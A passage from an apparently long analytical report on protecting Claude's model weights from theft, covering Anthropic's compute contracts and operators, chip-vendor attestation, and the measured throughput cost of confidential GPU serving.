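| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to May 2033 | Up to 1 GW | Microsoft resells Claude; location not stated |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Over 300 MW at the first site | Probably, given the higher usage limits announced with the deal |
| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | Not stated | Not stated |
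| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | Partly dependent on a building lease | Not stated |
| AMD | Instinct MI450 | Expected to exceed $20 billion | Planned from 2027 | Not yet |

Tom's Hardware notes that the S-1 also mentions deals it doesn't describe, so the list is incomplete.

Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool, so it could serve Claude to customers from any of these sites that is working and has suitable machines, though none of the contracts proves that it does. A site used only for research may also hold weights, possibly those of a model Anthropic hasn't released. A contract for ordinary processors needn't involve weights at all, since gateways and many of the tools AI agents use can run without them.

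Broadcom and AMD may not count as operators either, since they supply equipment and another company may run the data center that houses it. That leaves six probable operators: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. If all six held the weights and each had an independent 1% annual risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 5.9%.

OpenAI has also spread its computing across several companies. By October 2025 it had announced deals for six gigawatts with AMD and ten with Nvidia, and a $300 billion, five-year partnership with Oracle, according to Observer. Oracle runs data centers, so if OpenAI puts weights there, another company will host them besides Microsoft, its largest supplier that year. The AMD and Nvidia deals are more about which chips OpenAI will use than about whose buildings will house them.

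SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, has its own data centers. It said in its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site and selling computing there to Anthropic. A developer that owns its data centers can keep its weights away from outside operators and still have a competitor using the same site.

### Contracts that are hard to leave

If Anthropic discovered that one of its operators was insecure, it could remove its weights, but in most cases it would have to keep paying. Its contract with Amazon averages about $11 billion a year. If Anthropic spent at that rate for one year and then left, it would still owe about $99 billion. According to CNA, Anthropic must also pay Google the difference if it spends less than the minimum.

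The customer can leave these contracts early only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Whether a break-in counts as a serious breach depends on the security duties in the contract. The exit rights that Tom's Hardware lists include the right to leave if Nscale or Lambda misses delivery targets, or if Nscale misses availability targets. None of the listed rights specifically mentions security, though a general clause on material breach could cover a security failure.

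Anthropic could move its most valuable weights elsewhere and keep using the insecure site for smaller models or for work that needs no secret weights. But the customers that site had been serving would still need answers, and a developer short of capacity may have no better site to move them to.

Funding from suppliers makes these relationships even harder to end. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Broadcom's notes cover Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of coming due in cash. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Anthropic lost sales by moving its weights out of a site, it might also lose funding.

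### SpaceX: renting from a competitor

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use the full capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, Anthropic said it would get over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". It also announced higher usage limits for paying customers, who had been complaining about the existing ones.

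The timing suggests that Anthropic wanted the Memphis machines for serving, but they may not have handled all the extra requests. Anthropic could have moved research to Memphis and served customers on the machines this freed elsewhere.

At eight GPUs to a server, the site's 220,000 GPUs fill 27,500 servers. If a model needed two servers, the site could hold 13,750 complete copies. All of them would share one building and one owner, so the first few would account for most of the added risk.

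SpaceX is an unusual data center host because it could use the weights itself. An ordinary thief would have to find computing power or a buyer, but SpaceX develops Grok and already has the chips and engineers. Its relations with Anthropic had also been poor. In February, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, accused Claude of bias and called it "misanthropic and evil".

SpaceX also has a strong commercial reason to keep the weights safe. According to IBTimes UK, one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the customer was Anthropic. If SpaceX were caught stealing the weights, it would probably lose that business and face a lawsuit. This should deter the company's managers, but it does much less to deter an employee bribed by a foreign government or a hacker who has broken into SpaceX's network.

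Colossus 1 should be easier to protect because Anthropic is the only tenant. Anthropic doesn't have to worry about other customers' programs there, and it can reasonably ask for changes to the whole site. The agreements also cover capacity at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5. At that site, Anthropic has to consider whether SpaceX's own engineers use the same network or have access to the same control systems.

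Axios' account of the May deal covers capacity and usage limits but not how the companies would protect Claude's weights. An announcement about usage limits is unlikely to include such details, so their absence isn't evidence that the protection is weak.

The arrangement has since grown quickly:

| Date and source of the figure | Monthly payment at full capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, SpaceX's prospectus | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion through May 2029 |
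| September 2026, Anthropic's draft prospectus | Not reported | Up to $84.5 billion |
| October 2026, Anthropic's S-1 | About $3.1 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |

Anthropic expects to have all the capacity by December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The $120.5 billion is a maximum, and Anthropic may pay far less.

In May, SpaceX said that either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Under the later terms, neither company can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If either gave notice as soon as those periods expired, the agreements would end around April and June.

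The short notice period is better for security than the Amazon or Google terms in one respect. If Anthropic came to distrust the site, it could remove its weights on the day it gave notice and leave the contract three months later, after paying about $9.3 billion at the full rate.

But SpaceX can cancel too. Anthropic would then have 90 days to replace one of its largest sources of computing, and might have to accept another operator in a hurry. It would also have to clear about 300 servers a day at Colossus 1 alone. That is manageable if the disks are encrypted and deleting the keys is enough, but a lot of work if somebody has to inspect each disk.

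### What Anthropic tells investors about theft

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to their business. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's list includes theft of information about its models by states, hackers working for them, and insiders. Anthropic warns that people might take jobs there under false identities and that outsiders might pressure its employees to pass on secrets.

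Each of these methods would also work at a company that hosts the weights. Anthropic can interview its own applicants and watch its staff for strange behaviour, but it doesn't hire the technicians at a cloud company and may not know who they are.

Risk factors are a poor guide to how likely a theft is, because lawyers tend to list everything that could later lead to a lawsuit. The S-1's account of a training delay is more informative. Anthropic delayed the main training run of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and other intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

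The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up time for security, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would take a site offline for a month if the site was already serving Claude. New models earn most of Anthropic's revenue, so releasing one a month late may be expensive. But that cost comes later and is hard to measure, and the computing set aside for the model can do other work in the meantime. Taking a serving site offline would turn paying customers away immediately.

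Anthropic warns of harm to its business if the computing it gets from other companies is "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". That warning is about access to machines, but dependence also raises the risk of theft, because a developer that can't do without a supplier is in a weak position to demand better security.

### Sites abroad

Anthropic's deal with Amazon includes serving capacity in Europe and Asia. Axios explains that customers in regulated industries often need to store their data in a particular country or region.

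Data-residency rules apply to the customer's data, not to the model's weights, but their wording determines whether the weights must also be in the country. If a rule covers only storage, the developer can keep the records in the country and send each request to a copy of the model elsewhere. If the rule also bars sending text abroad for processing, the developer must put the weights on machines in that country.

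When weights are stored abroad, the developer has a harder time vetting the people who could reach them. A foreign government may be able to order a local company to give it access to its data center, or recruit a technician who has family in the country. The developer's security staff may be a long flight away. A regional copy also stays in the country when demand is low.

A developer with weights abroad may also have to change its plans at short notice if the US government restricts exports of its model. The Commerce Department lifted such restrictions on two of Anthropic's models in late June 2026, according to Newsbeast, but it could impose them again.

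Security can also be a reason to use data centers abroad. Newsbeast reports that Anthropic faces growing and better organised opposition to new data centers, which could make computing power harder to get. A carefully chosen site in a friendly country may be safer than a domestic one that a developer rents in a rush.

It also matters whether the foreign site brings in a new company. Suppose Amazon's shared risk is 1% a year and a site in another country adds an independent 0.3% for local staff and authorities, for a total of 1.3%. If the developer instead adds a new domestic operator with its own 1% risk, the total is 2.0%. The foreign site is safer in this example, but it would not be if the local risk exceeded 1%, which could easily happen in a country whose intelligence services are actively trying to steal AI models.

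### Whether a large cloud defends weights better

The usual reply to concerns about outside operators is that a large cloud company may be better at security than an AI laboratory. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have spent many years defending data centers for banks and governments, while Anthropic was founded in 2021 and is only now moving into dedicated sites. Its first few buildings may have mistakes that a cloud company made and corrected long ago.

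More operators mean a higher risk of theft only if they all defend the weights about equally well. Suppose a developer's own site has a 2% annual risk of theft and a cloud has 0.3%. Moving everything to that cloud would cut the risk by 85%. Using six such clouds, with independent risks, would give a combined risk of 1.8%, still slightly below that of the developer's site. A seventh would push the total above 2%.

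If the developer instead keeps its own site and adds the cloud, the risk of theft rises from 2% to 2.3%. Adding an operator, however secure, can't reduce the risk unless the developer removes the weights from somewhere else. A developer therefore has good reason to replace a weak site with a more secure cloud, but the cloud's security doesn't justify using both.

A cloud provider's defences are largely there to keep outsiders out and customers apart. They don't normally protect customers from the provider itself, because its administrators control the host software and its senior managers decide who may enter the building. A bank that rents machines from Amazon has little reason to fear that Amazon will use its data to start a rival bank, but Anthropic rents from companies that already build competing models. An intelligence service could also try to recruit the provider's administrators.

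A developer could get much of the benefit of both arrangements by using a cloud provider's buildings and guards while keeping control of the host software and the keys. The provider's experience would protect the weights from outsiders, and the developer would need to trust the provider's staff less, though how much less depends on whether the hardware stops them from reading a machine's memory.

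Outsiders can't tell whether using many suppliers has made Claude's weights more or less safe than keeping them in a single building owned by Anthropic, because they lack comparable figures on each operator's defences. The contracts show that Anthropic has mostly added suppliers rather than replaced them. Its largest agreements run into the 2030s, and as long as demand exceeds what it can serve, it has little reason to leave a less secure site when a more secure one opens.

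## Serving the same weights on Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD chips

A developer that rents from several clouds often has to use several kinds of chip. Google rents out its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Amazon has designed one called Trainium. Anthropic serves Claude on both and on Nvidia's GPUs, and plans to add AMD's from 2027. Each kind of chip needs its own serving stack, and a thief who finds a flaw in any stack can steal the same weights.

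### What a second kind of chip saves

An accelerator reads model parameters from memory for every token, so a developer that wants cheap tokens looks for chips with large, fast memory and low rent. According to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), each Trainium3 chip has 144 gigabytes of memory and can read 4.9 terabytes per second. A terabyte of weights would fit on seven of these chips or thirteen of Nvidia's older H100s, with little room left for conversations in either case. The price per token also depends on the rent and on how well the software uses the chip.

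Amazon reports that Decart, which makes AI video models, generates frames four times faster on Trainium3 at half the cost of GPUs. According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, a forthcoming TPU offers 80% more performance per dollar than earlier generations when serving large mixture-of-experts models. Both figures come from the sellers. Amazon's covers one customer's video model and Google's compares only its own chips, so neither shows how the cost of serving the same language model differs between rival chips.

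Anthropic can make that measurement with its own models, and it keeps buying chips from Nvidia's competitors. In 2025 it announced plans to use up to one million of Google's TPUs, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Google Cloud's chief executive attributed the order to "strong price-performance". But Anthropic is short of machines, so it may buy chips that are no cheaper than Nvidia's because it can get them. Amazon has connected more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips in a cluster it built with Anthropic. A developer whose software ran only on Nvidia's chips could not have used the TPUs or the Trainium2 chips.

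Supporting a second type of chip pays off mainly at large scale. Suppose the second chip cuts serving costs by 20%, but keeping the model running on it takes 50 engineers at $1 million a year each. A thousand of the $24-an-hour servers cost about $210 million a year, so the chip saves about $42 million, less than the $50 million for the engineers. With 10,000 servers, it saves about $420 million, and the engineers still cost $50 million.

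A second vendor's chips also give the developer bargaining power over the first vendor, but only if its software already runs on both. A developer may therefore keep a small service running on chips it barely needs. It could get much of the same bargaining power by running a small or outdated model on them, without copying its best weights to another stack.

### Moving a model to another chip

Engineers first convert the weights, which are often stored as 16-bit numbers, to formats that the new chip handles well. Trainium3 supports two smaller formats, MXFP8 and MXFP4, in which each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor. Including that factor, a weight takes up 8.25 or 4.25 bits, so a trillion-parameter model shrinks from 2,000 gigabytes to about 1,030 or 530. Each format adds another complete set of weights to storage, and smaller files take less time to steal.

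Engineers also have to divide the weights differently for each type of chip. Anthropic spreads its models over tens of chips or more, and the best division depends on each chip's memory and connections. The developer can store a divided copy for each platform, or divide one shared file every time a replica starts, which makes startup slower. The conversion program has to read the full weights and write a new copy, so whoever runs it needs the kind of access that RAND's SL3 limits to 20 people.

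Next, a compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for the chip. It needs the size and order of the operations but usually not the values of the weights, so engineers can compile on a machine that doesn't have the weights. But the compiled program later runs with full access to them, so an attacker who tampers with the build system could add code that copies them out. A developer with four software stacks has to secure four build systems, or one that runs four vendors' tools.

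Programmers then write fast routines by hand for the operations that take the most time. They can do most of this work with random numbers instead of real weights. Google is trying to reduce the work by making PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, run natively on TPUs. DataCentreNews UK reports that selected customers are trying a preview. Easier porting would save developers money, but it would also encourage more of them to put their weights on a second stack.

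The new machines also need drivers, which run on the server's main processor, and firmware, which runs on the accelerator. The chip's vendor writes both, and the developer may not be able to inspect all the code. Because this software manages the accelerator's memory, a flaw in it can expose the weights even if the developer's own programs are secure.

Finally, the engineers check that the model gives equally good answers on the new chip by sending the same requests to both platforms and comparing the outputs. The test machines therefore need the real weights, and the engineers have to repeat the tests whenever the software changes. If engineers can log in to test machines more easily than to the ones that serve customers, a thief will try the test machines first.

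When a test fails, the fault may be in the chip vendor's compiler or driver. Letting the vendor's engineers onto a machine running the model may be the quickest way to find it, but this gives outsiders access to the weights. Writing a short program that reproduces the fault without the weights is safer, though it can be hard.

### Three faults in Claude's servers

Claude's answers got worse for some users in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate faults. Two of them occurred only on TPUs, even though Anthropic tries to provide the same quality on every chip. The report describes no theft or attempted theft.

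The fault that was unrelated to chip type sent some requests to servers meant for very long texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.

The first TPU fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a few users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

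The history of the other TPU fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable next token. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler ran some operations in a 32-bit format because the chip handles that format faster. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008, for example, both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format but stay distinct in the 32-bit one. Two parts of the program could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could disappear from the list.

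Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after fixing what it believed to be the cause. The workaround had been hiding a second flaw, in an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. The operation returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model settings. The fault could also depend on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method.

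A security flaw could stay hidden in one vendor's software in the same way. It might take longer to find, because the users who complained about Thai characters in their answers would not notice a thief reading an accelerator's memory.

Anthropic's engineers reproduced the flaw in a short program, which they shared with the Google engineers who had developed the operation. Testing how a program sorts probabilities doesn't require Claude's weights, so Google could investigate without them. But a fault that appears only when the whole model is running puts more pressure on a developer to give the vendor access to the weights. Privacy rules that limited engineers' access to users' conversations had already slowed Anthropic's investigation. Strict limits on access to weights would probably slow some repairs too, and a developer with angry customers may be tempted to relax those limits.

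### What each vendor's hardware can prove

A developer can require attestation before it releases the key that decrypts its weights, but vendors differ in what their hardware can prove and who signs the proof. The table covers only the accelerators, not the servers' main processors.

| | Nvidia | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium | AMD Instinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the accelerator itself provide attestation? | Yes, since the H100 | Google attests TPU servers for its own services | The server's software is covered; separate attestation of the chip unknown | No secure enclave on the chip; protection depends on the main processor |
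| Are links between chips encrypted? | Yes, starting with the Blackwell generation | Yes between servers; direct links between chips unknown | A goal in 2024; current state unknown | Unknown |
| Can outside customers use it to protect weights? | Yes | Apparently not yet; a suitable TPU is "coming soon" | Yes, if they trust Amazon | Unknown |
| Who holds the root keys? | Presumably Nvidia | Google | Amazon | Unknown |

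Nvidia is ahead on this measure. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* describes the H100 as the first GPU to support confidential computing. Nvidia made the feature generally available in 2024. The chip signs its report with a key the manufacturer built into it. But the H100 doesn't encrypt the weights in its own memory and relies instead on access controls that block outside requests to read them. RAND's SL4 also requires protection against physical attacks, and RAND noted in 2024 that the H100 lacked it.

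Customers can already use this protection on other companies' machines. Google Cloud rents out Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in virtual machines that encrypt traffic between the main processor and the GPU. The customer needs proof from both chips, so it has to trust both manufacturers. The security company CENSUS used the chip vendors' attestation services when it examined H100s alongside Intel processors on Google's cloud.

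AMD's main processors have had confidential computing for years, but its accelerators don't fully support it. Jang describes a method that connects an AMD accelerator to the main processor's protected memory through an encrypted link. The accelerator has no secure enclave of its own, so the security of the weights depends on the processor and the link. Researchers have already successfully attacked the processor's protection. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs describe this kind of setup as a fallback and warn that it may leak information through side channels, such as the timing of operations.

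### Google's Private AI Compute

Jang reports that a Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. A month later, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) described a "hardened TPU platform" with comparable protection. Both accounts can be right, because Google built the platform for its own AI features and customers may not be able to rent it.

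Private AI Compute lets a phone send personal data to a Gemini model without exposing it to Google's staff. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each server reports what software it is running. On TPU servers, a Google security chip called Titan anchors the report.
2. Borg Prime, the program that assigns work across Google's data centers, checks the server's report and issues a signed token that expires after a limited time.
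3. Servers connect only to others with valid tokens, and encrypt what they send each other.
4. The phone encrypts its request so that only an approved server can get it decrypted. The request then passes through several protected servers to a TPU server, which runs the model.

Nobody can log in to the TPU servers to run commands, even in an emergency. Google designed the system to protect users' data, but this restriction should help protect the weights too. Weights are harder to protect in one respect, because they stay in memory for as long as the server runs, while the system discards a user's data after the session.

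Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the system for Google in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. Their team of ten consultants at the security company NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the work. They found some flaws but concluded that the system protects users well against rogue employees. Google as a whole could still get at the data, for example by making Borg Prime approve a modified server. The reviewers consider this unavoidable, because a company that designs a chip can always build in a way to extract data.

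This limitation doesn't matter for Gemini's weights, which already belong to Google. But if Anthropic put Claude's weights on the same platform, it would have to trust Google, a competitor, not to misuse Google's own approval system.

Google is preparing a chip, the TPU 8tx, for outside customers concerned about keeping their weights secret. It describes the chip as "optimized for secure and confidential inference" and intends it partly for organisations that run frontier models. Until Google explains who can check the attestation and who holds the keys, customers can't judge how much the chip would protect their weights from Google.

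### Amazon's Nitro

Amazon's protection for Trainium comes mainly from Nitro, the hardware and software beneath its rented machines. Separate cards handle networking, storage and management, so the host software has little to do. According to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), Amazon's staff cannot log in to the host or read a customer's memory, and Amazon's service terms also restrict their access. In 2026, Amazon added a component that isolates virtual machines from each other, with a 330,000-line machine-checked mathematical proof that it does so.

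AWS (2025) also lets customers verify the software on their own machines, including those with AI chips. The customer builds a disk image containing the operating system and serving software and gets a hash, a short code calculated from the image's entire contents. When a machine starts, a virtual security device called NitroTPM measures the software running on it. Amazon's key service releases the decryption key for the weights only if the measurement matches the hash. In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an Amazon product manager says this works on Trainium2 and advises customers who want to lock out their own staff to leave remote login software out of the image.

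Every new software version has a new hash, which somebody has to approve. If a developer has four serving stacks and updates each one weekly, it has to approve 208 versions a year. If an attacker gets a malicious version approved, machines running it will receive the key, so each approval needs careful scrutiny.

Amazon's protections on the accelerator itself are less clear. The security device belongs to the server, and the talk describes the AI chip as inside the server's protected boundary. AWS lists memory encryption for its main processors but not for Trainium. AWSInsider (2024) reported that Amazon considered encryption a requirement for all externally accessible links between accelerators, but it is unknown whether Trainium's links now meet that requirement.

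Customers can keep their keys outside Amazon, but an outside key server still relies on Amazon to describe the machine truthfully, because Amazon's certificate authority signs the attestation reports, according to AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*. On a rented Trainium server, Amazon makes the chip, runs the building and signs the report. On an Nvidia server in the same building, Nvidia signs for the GPU, so it should be harder for Amazon alone to fake a complete report. That separation matters most to a developer that suspects the cloud company. Nitro may protect the weights just as well against an outside hacker or a single dishonest technician.

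### The least protected stack

Jang argues that the weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data center they run on. They are actually somewhat less secure than that, because the other stacks add risks of their own. As with operators, one weak stack can add more risk than several strong ones combined.

Sending only a small share of requests to a poorly secured stack reduces the savings far more than the risk. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. If a new chip were 20% cheaper, moving 2% of that work to it would save about $10 million and moving half would save about $240 million, but the added risk of theft would be nearly the same. A developer should therefore be most suspicious of trials, overflow capacity and little-used backup platforms that hold the weights of its best models.

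A developer can keep its most sensitive model on the best-protected chips and use the others for smaller models. Jang warns that this rule gets harder to follow as the fleet becomes more varied. It would also be expensive for Anthropic. If only Nvidia's chips qualified, Anthropic couldn't serve that model on TPUs or Trainium, whose suppliers account for more than half of the spending in its listed contracts.

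### When one vendor has a flaw

Using several kinds of chip makes the service more reliable. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance per year of a flaw that forces the developer to switch off every machine using that vendor's chips. A developer that relies on one vendor has a 5% chance of losing its whole service. If it splits its capacity equally among three vendors, and their flaws are independent, it has a 14.3% chance of losing at least a third of its capacity but only about a 0.01% chance of losing everything in the same year.

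The 14.3% figure is the one that matters for secrecy, because thieves need only one such flaw to steal the weights if they exploit it before anyone discovers it. Having copies on the other two stacks does not prevent this. The TPU faults of 2025 did not affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's resale services, but a thief who had stolen the weights from the affected servers would not have needed to break into the others.

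Using several stacks can still help protect the weights if the developer learns of a flaw before thieves use it. A developer with only one stack must either shut down its service or keep running on machines it knows are vulnerable. A developer with three can remove the weights from the affected machines and keep serving most of its customers, which is easier if it has spare capacity.

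## What attested, encrypted serving costs

Confidential computing and attestation can keep a machine's operator from reading the weights, but they slow serving down. In published tests of Nvidia's version, throughput fell by anywhere from about 1% to well over a third, depending heavily on the serving software and how often the machine has to load a model.

### An attested start, step by step

Anthropic names the security of model weights as one of two main reasons for serving models this way. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, before any machine starts, the developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays on the developer's key server. A thief who copies both the weights file and the encrypted data key still can't read the weights.

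Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how Nvidia's accelerators fit into such a system. On a server with these chips, the start goes roughly as follows:

1. The operator starts a *confidential virtual machine*. The main processor encrypts its memory with keys that the operator's own software doesn't have. As the machine starts, it records a hash of each layer of software it loads.
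2. The accelerator starts in confidential mode. It switches off debugging features, blocks outside access to its memory, and agrees on a temporary key with the virtual machine so that the two can encrypt what they send each other.
3. The virtual machine sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator returns a signed report containing that number and measurements of its own firmware. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't reuse an old report.
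4. The server's processor platform signs a similar report about the virtual machine. The virtual machine sends both reports to the key server, along with a temporary public key.
5. The key server checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and makes sure that nobody has revoked them. It then compares the measurements with approved values. Nvidia publishes these for its firmware and drivers, and the developer keeps its own list for the serving software.
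6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the data key with the temporary public key, so that only this virtual machine can use it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts them again for the trip to the accelerator. The accelerator decrypts them, and the replica can start serving.

Ordinary serving software can run inside a confidential virtual machine. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that earlier forms of confidential computing required purpose-built programs, while confidential virtual machines behave much like other virtual machines. A developer can also have an outside service check the attestation, as Cohere does with an Intel service for its encrypted product.

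Checking the reports adds little time. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs on a server with one Nvidia H200. Their checking program ran on the same server, so the time excludes the delay of contacting a distant key server. They also skipped one signature check because their processor was a pre-production model.

### Where the key server sits

The key server is easiest to run in the cloud that hosts the replicas, because that cloud's key service may already support attestation reports. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account there could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights without attacking any protected machine. The cloud company could technically do the same.

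A developer can avoid this by running its own key server elsewhere. It then has to build a secure server, including the code that checks attestation reports, and every new replica has to reach that server over an outside network. RAND's SL4 and SL5 require the key to stay inside the protected hardware, which effectively means running the key service there too. That is difficult on some current systems because they give the protected machine no permanent storage.

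For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline until a machine needs the weights. This works for a fleet that starts a few replicas a week, but a developer that adds machines whenever traffic rises would need the key server online almost all the time.

Developers also have to remove versions from the list of approved software. If a version with a known flaw stays on the list, a thief can start that version, pass attestation, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. A developer that approves 208 versions a year, as in the earlier example of four serving stacks, has to remove about as many.

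### Throughput once the model is running

Results from tests on single H100s and H200s vary widely, even for models of similar size. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on protected and ordinary H100s rented on Microsoft's Azure. The protected H100s produced 4 to 8% fewer tokens, and the loss shrank as batches and prompts got larger.

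*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger loss on Google's cloud. A 7-billion-parameter model lost 15.0% of its throughput and a 30-billion-parameter one lost 17.5%. The paper's own figures are 17.7% and 21.1%, because it divides the difference by the throughput with protection on rather than off. The first token also took 22 to 28% longer to arrive.

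The most favourable results come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They tested a server with eight B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, with protection on and off, and changed nothing else.

| Test | Hardware | Model size | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion | 4–8% |
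| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 and 30 billion | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8 billion | 35–63%, as reported |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 8 billion | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | One B200 | 72 billion | About 1% in most tests |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Four or eight B200s | 229 billion | 1.5% or about 3% |

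Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of protection, so they have a commercial reason to find that the loss is small. But they also report the bad results for standard software and explain them in enough detail for others to check. They say Nvidia also reports a loss in the low single digits, but Nvidia sells the chips. No independent group appears to have repeated the B200 tests.

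The average loss understates the effect of protection on a busy server. Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running and raised that number in steps. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the protected server reached its limit of 0.84 requests per second at 32 simultaneous requests. The unprotected server kept improving up to 40 simultaneous requests, where it handled 1.01 per second. At 32, a typical user waited 20.8 seconds for the first token with protection and 2.9 seconds without it. This gap was much smaller once both servers were full. A developer that tests protection only on a quiet server may therefore buy too few machines. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15 to 25% more capacity on similar hardware, then testing with real traffic.

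### A fixed cost for every command

On the B200s, nearly all the loss came from communication. The accelerators did their arithmetic about as fast with protection as without it.

To produce the next token for each user in a batch, the main processor sends the accelerator a long series of commands, each of which starts one small piece of the calculation. With protection on, every command goes through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. The extra time per token is therefore:

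extra time = number of commands × 12 microseconds

Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates a language model and sends about 181 commands per token. Protection raised the time per token from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. They then recorded the whole series in advance as what Nvidia calls a *CUDA graph*, which the accelerator can replay after a single command. With the recording, protection raised the time only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

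Real serving software rarely records all its commands in one piece. The engine vLLM splits the recording at every attention layer, so it still sent about 185 commands per token in a test with a 9-billion-parameter model and a batch of only eight requests. The time per token rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and output fell by a third. Larger batches take longer to compute but need about the same number of commands, so the extra 2.3 milliseconds become a smaller share of the total time. Asad and Grunseid expect the added time to fall to about 15% at normal batch sizes.

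Protection also slows engines that start on the next token while the accelerator is still copying the last result to the main processor. With protection on, the copy holds up the program that schedules the work, so the accelerator sits idle. This caused the 34 to 39% loss in SGLang, another open-source engine. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, the median loss across ten combinations of prompt and answer length was 1.2%, and the worst was 6.5%.

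This change is not yet standard in the main serving engines. A large laboratory has engineers who can make it, but a smaller developer that turns on protection and runs the software unmodified may lose a third of its output.

Nobody has shown that software fully explains the other results. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of under 8% when running a small model with vLLM on an H100. Schambach and colleagues measured a loss several times as large with a model of similar size, but they used an H200 and different software. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Schambach and colleagues traced their losses to particular commands.

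### A cost for every byte between chips

The accelerators that share a large model constantly exchange intermediate results. Blackwell chips can encrypt this traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's measurements, encryption reduced the speed of large transfers by about 11 to 18%.

The effect of slower transfers on the whole service depends on how much time the chips spend waiting for data from each other. If transfers take 12% longer and the chips spend a fifth of their time waiting for them, each token takes 2.4% longer. Larger batches don't remove this delay, because they also move more data.

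The developer can reduce this overhead by dividing the model differently. Some methods split each layer's arithmetic over all the accelerators, which then combine their results after every layer. Asad and Grunseid ran the 229-billion-parameter MiniMax-M2.7 this way. Protection slowed it by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, and the four GPUs still produced 94% as much output as the eight. For that model, using four GPUs would make each token much cheaper even without protection.

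Most of the encrypted traffic comes from reading the prompt, so encryption reduces output proportionally more when answers are short. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, MiniMax-M2.7 produced 14.4% less output when answers were 256 tokens long and 1.1% less when they were 2,048. A model that writes long chains of reasoning would therefore lose a smaller share of its output than one that sorts emails into folders.

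The H100 can't encrypt NVLink traffic. According to Chrapek and colleagues, multiple H100s must therefore communicate through the host to stay protected, which is much slower. Their 4 to 8% overhead figure applies only to models that fit on one chip, which excludes frontier models.

### What the percentages come to in money

The table applies three losses to the hypothetical $24-an-hour server, at 60% utilization and a price of $2 per million tokens. The last column shows how much each loss would have added to the $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may already pay some of this cost, and much of its fleet uses other chips, so the column only gives a sense of scale.

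| Throughput lost | Cost per million tokens | Gross margin | Added to Anthropic's half-year bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.11 | 44% | – |
| 3% | $1.15 | 43% | $74 million |
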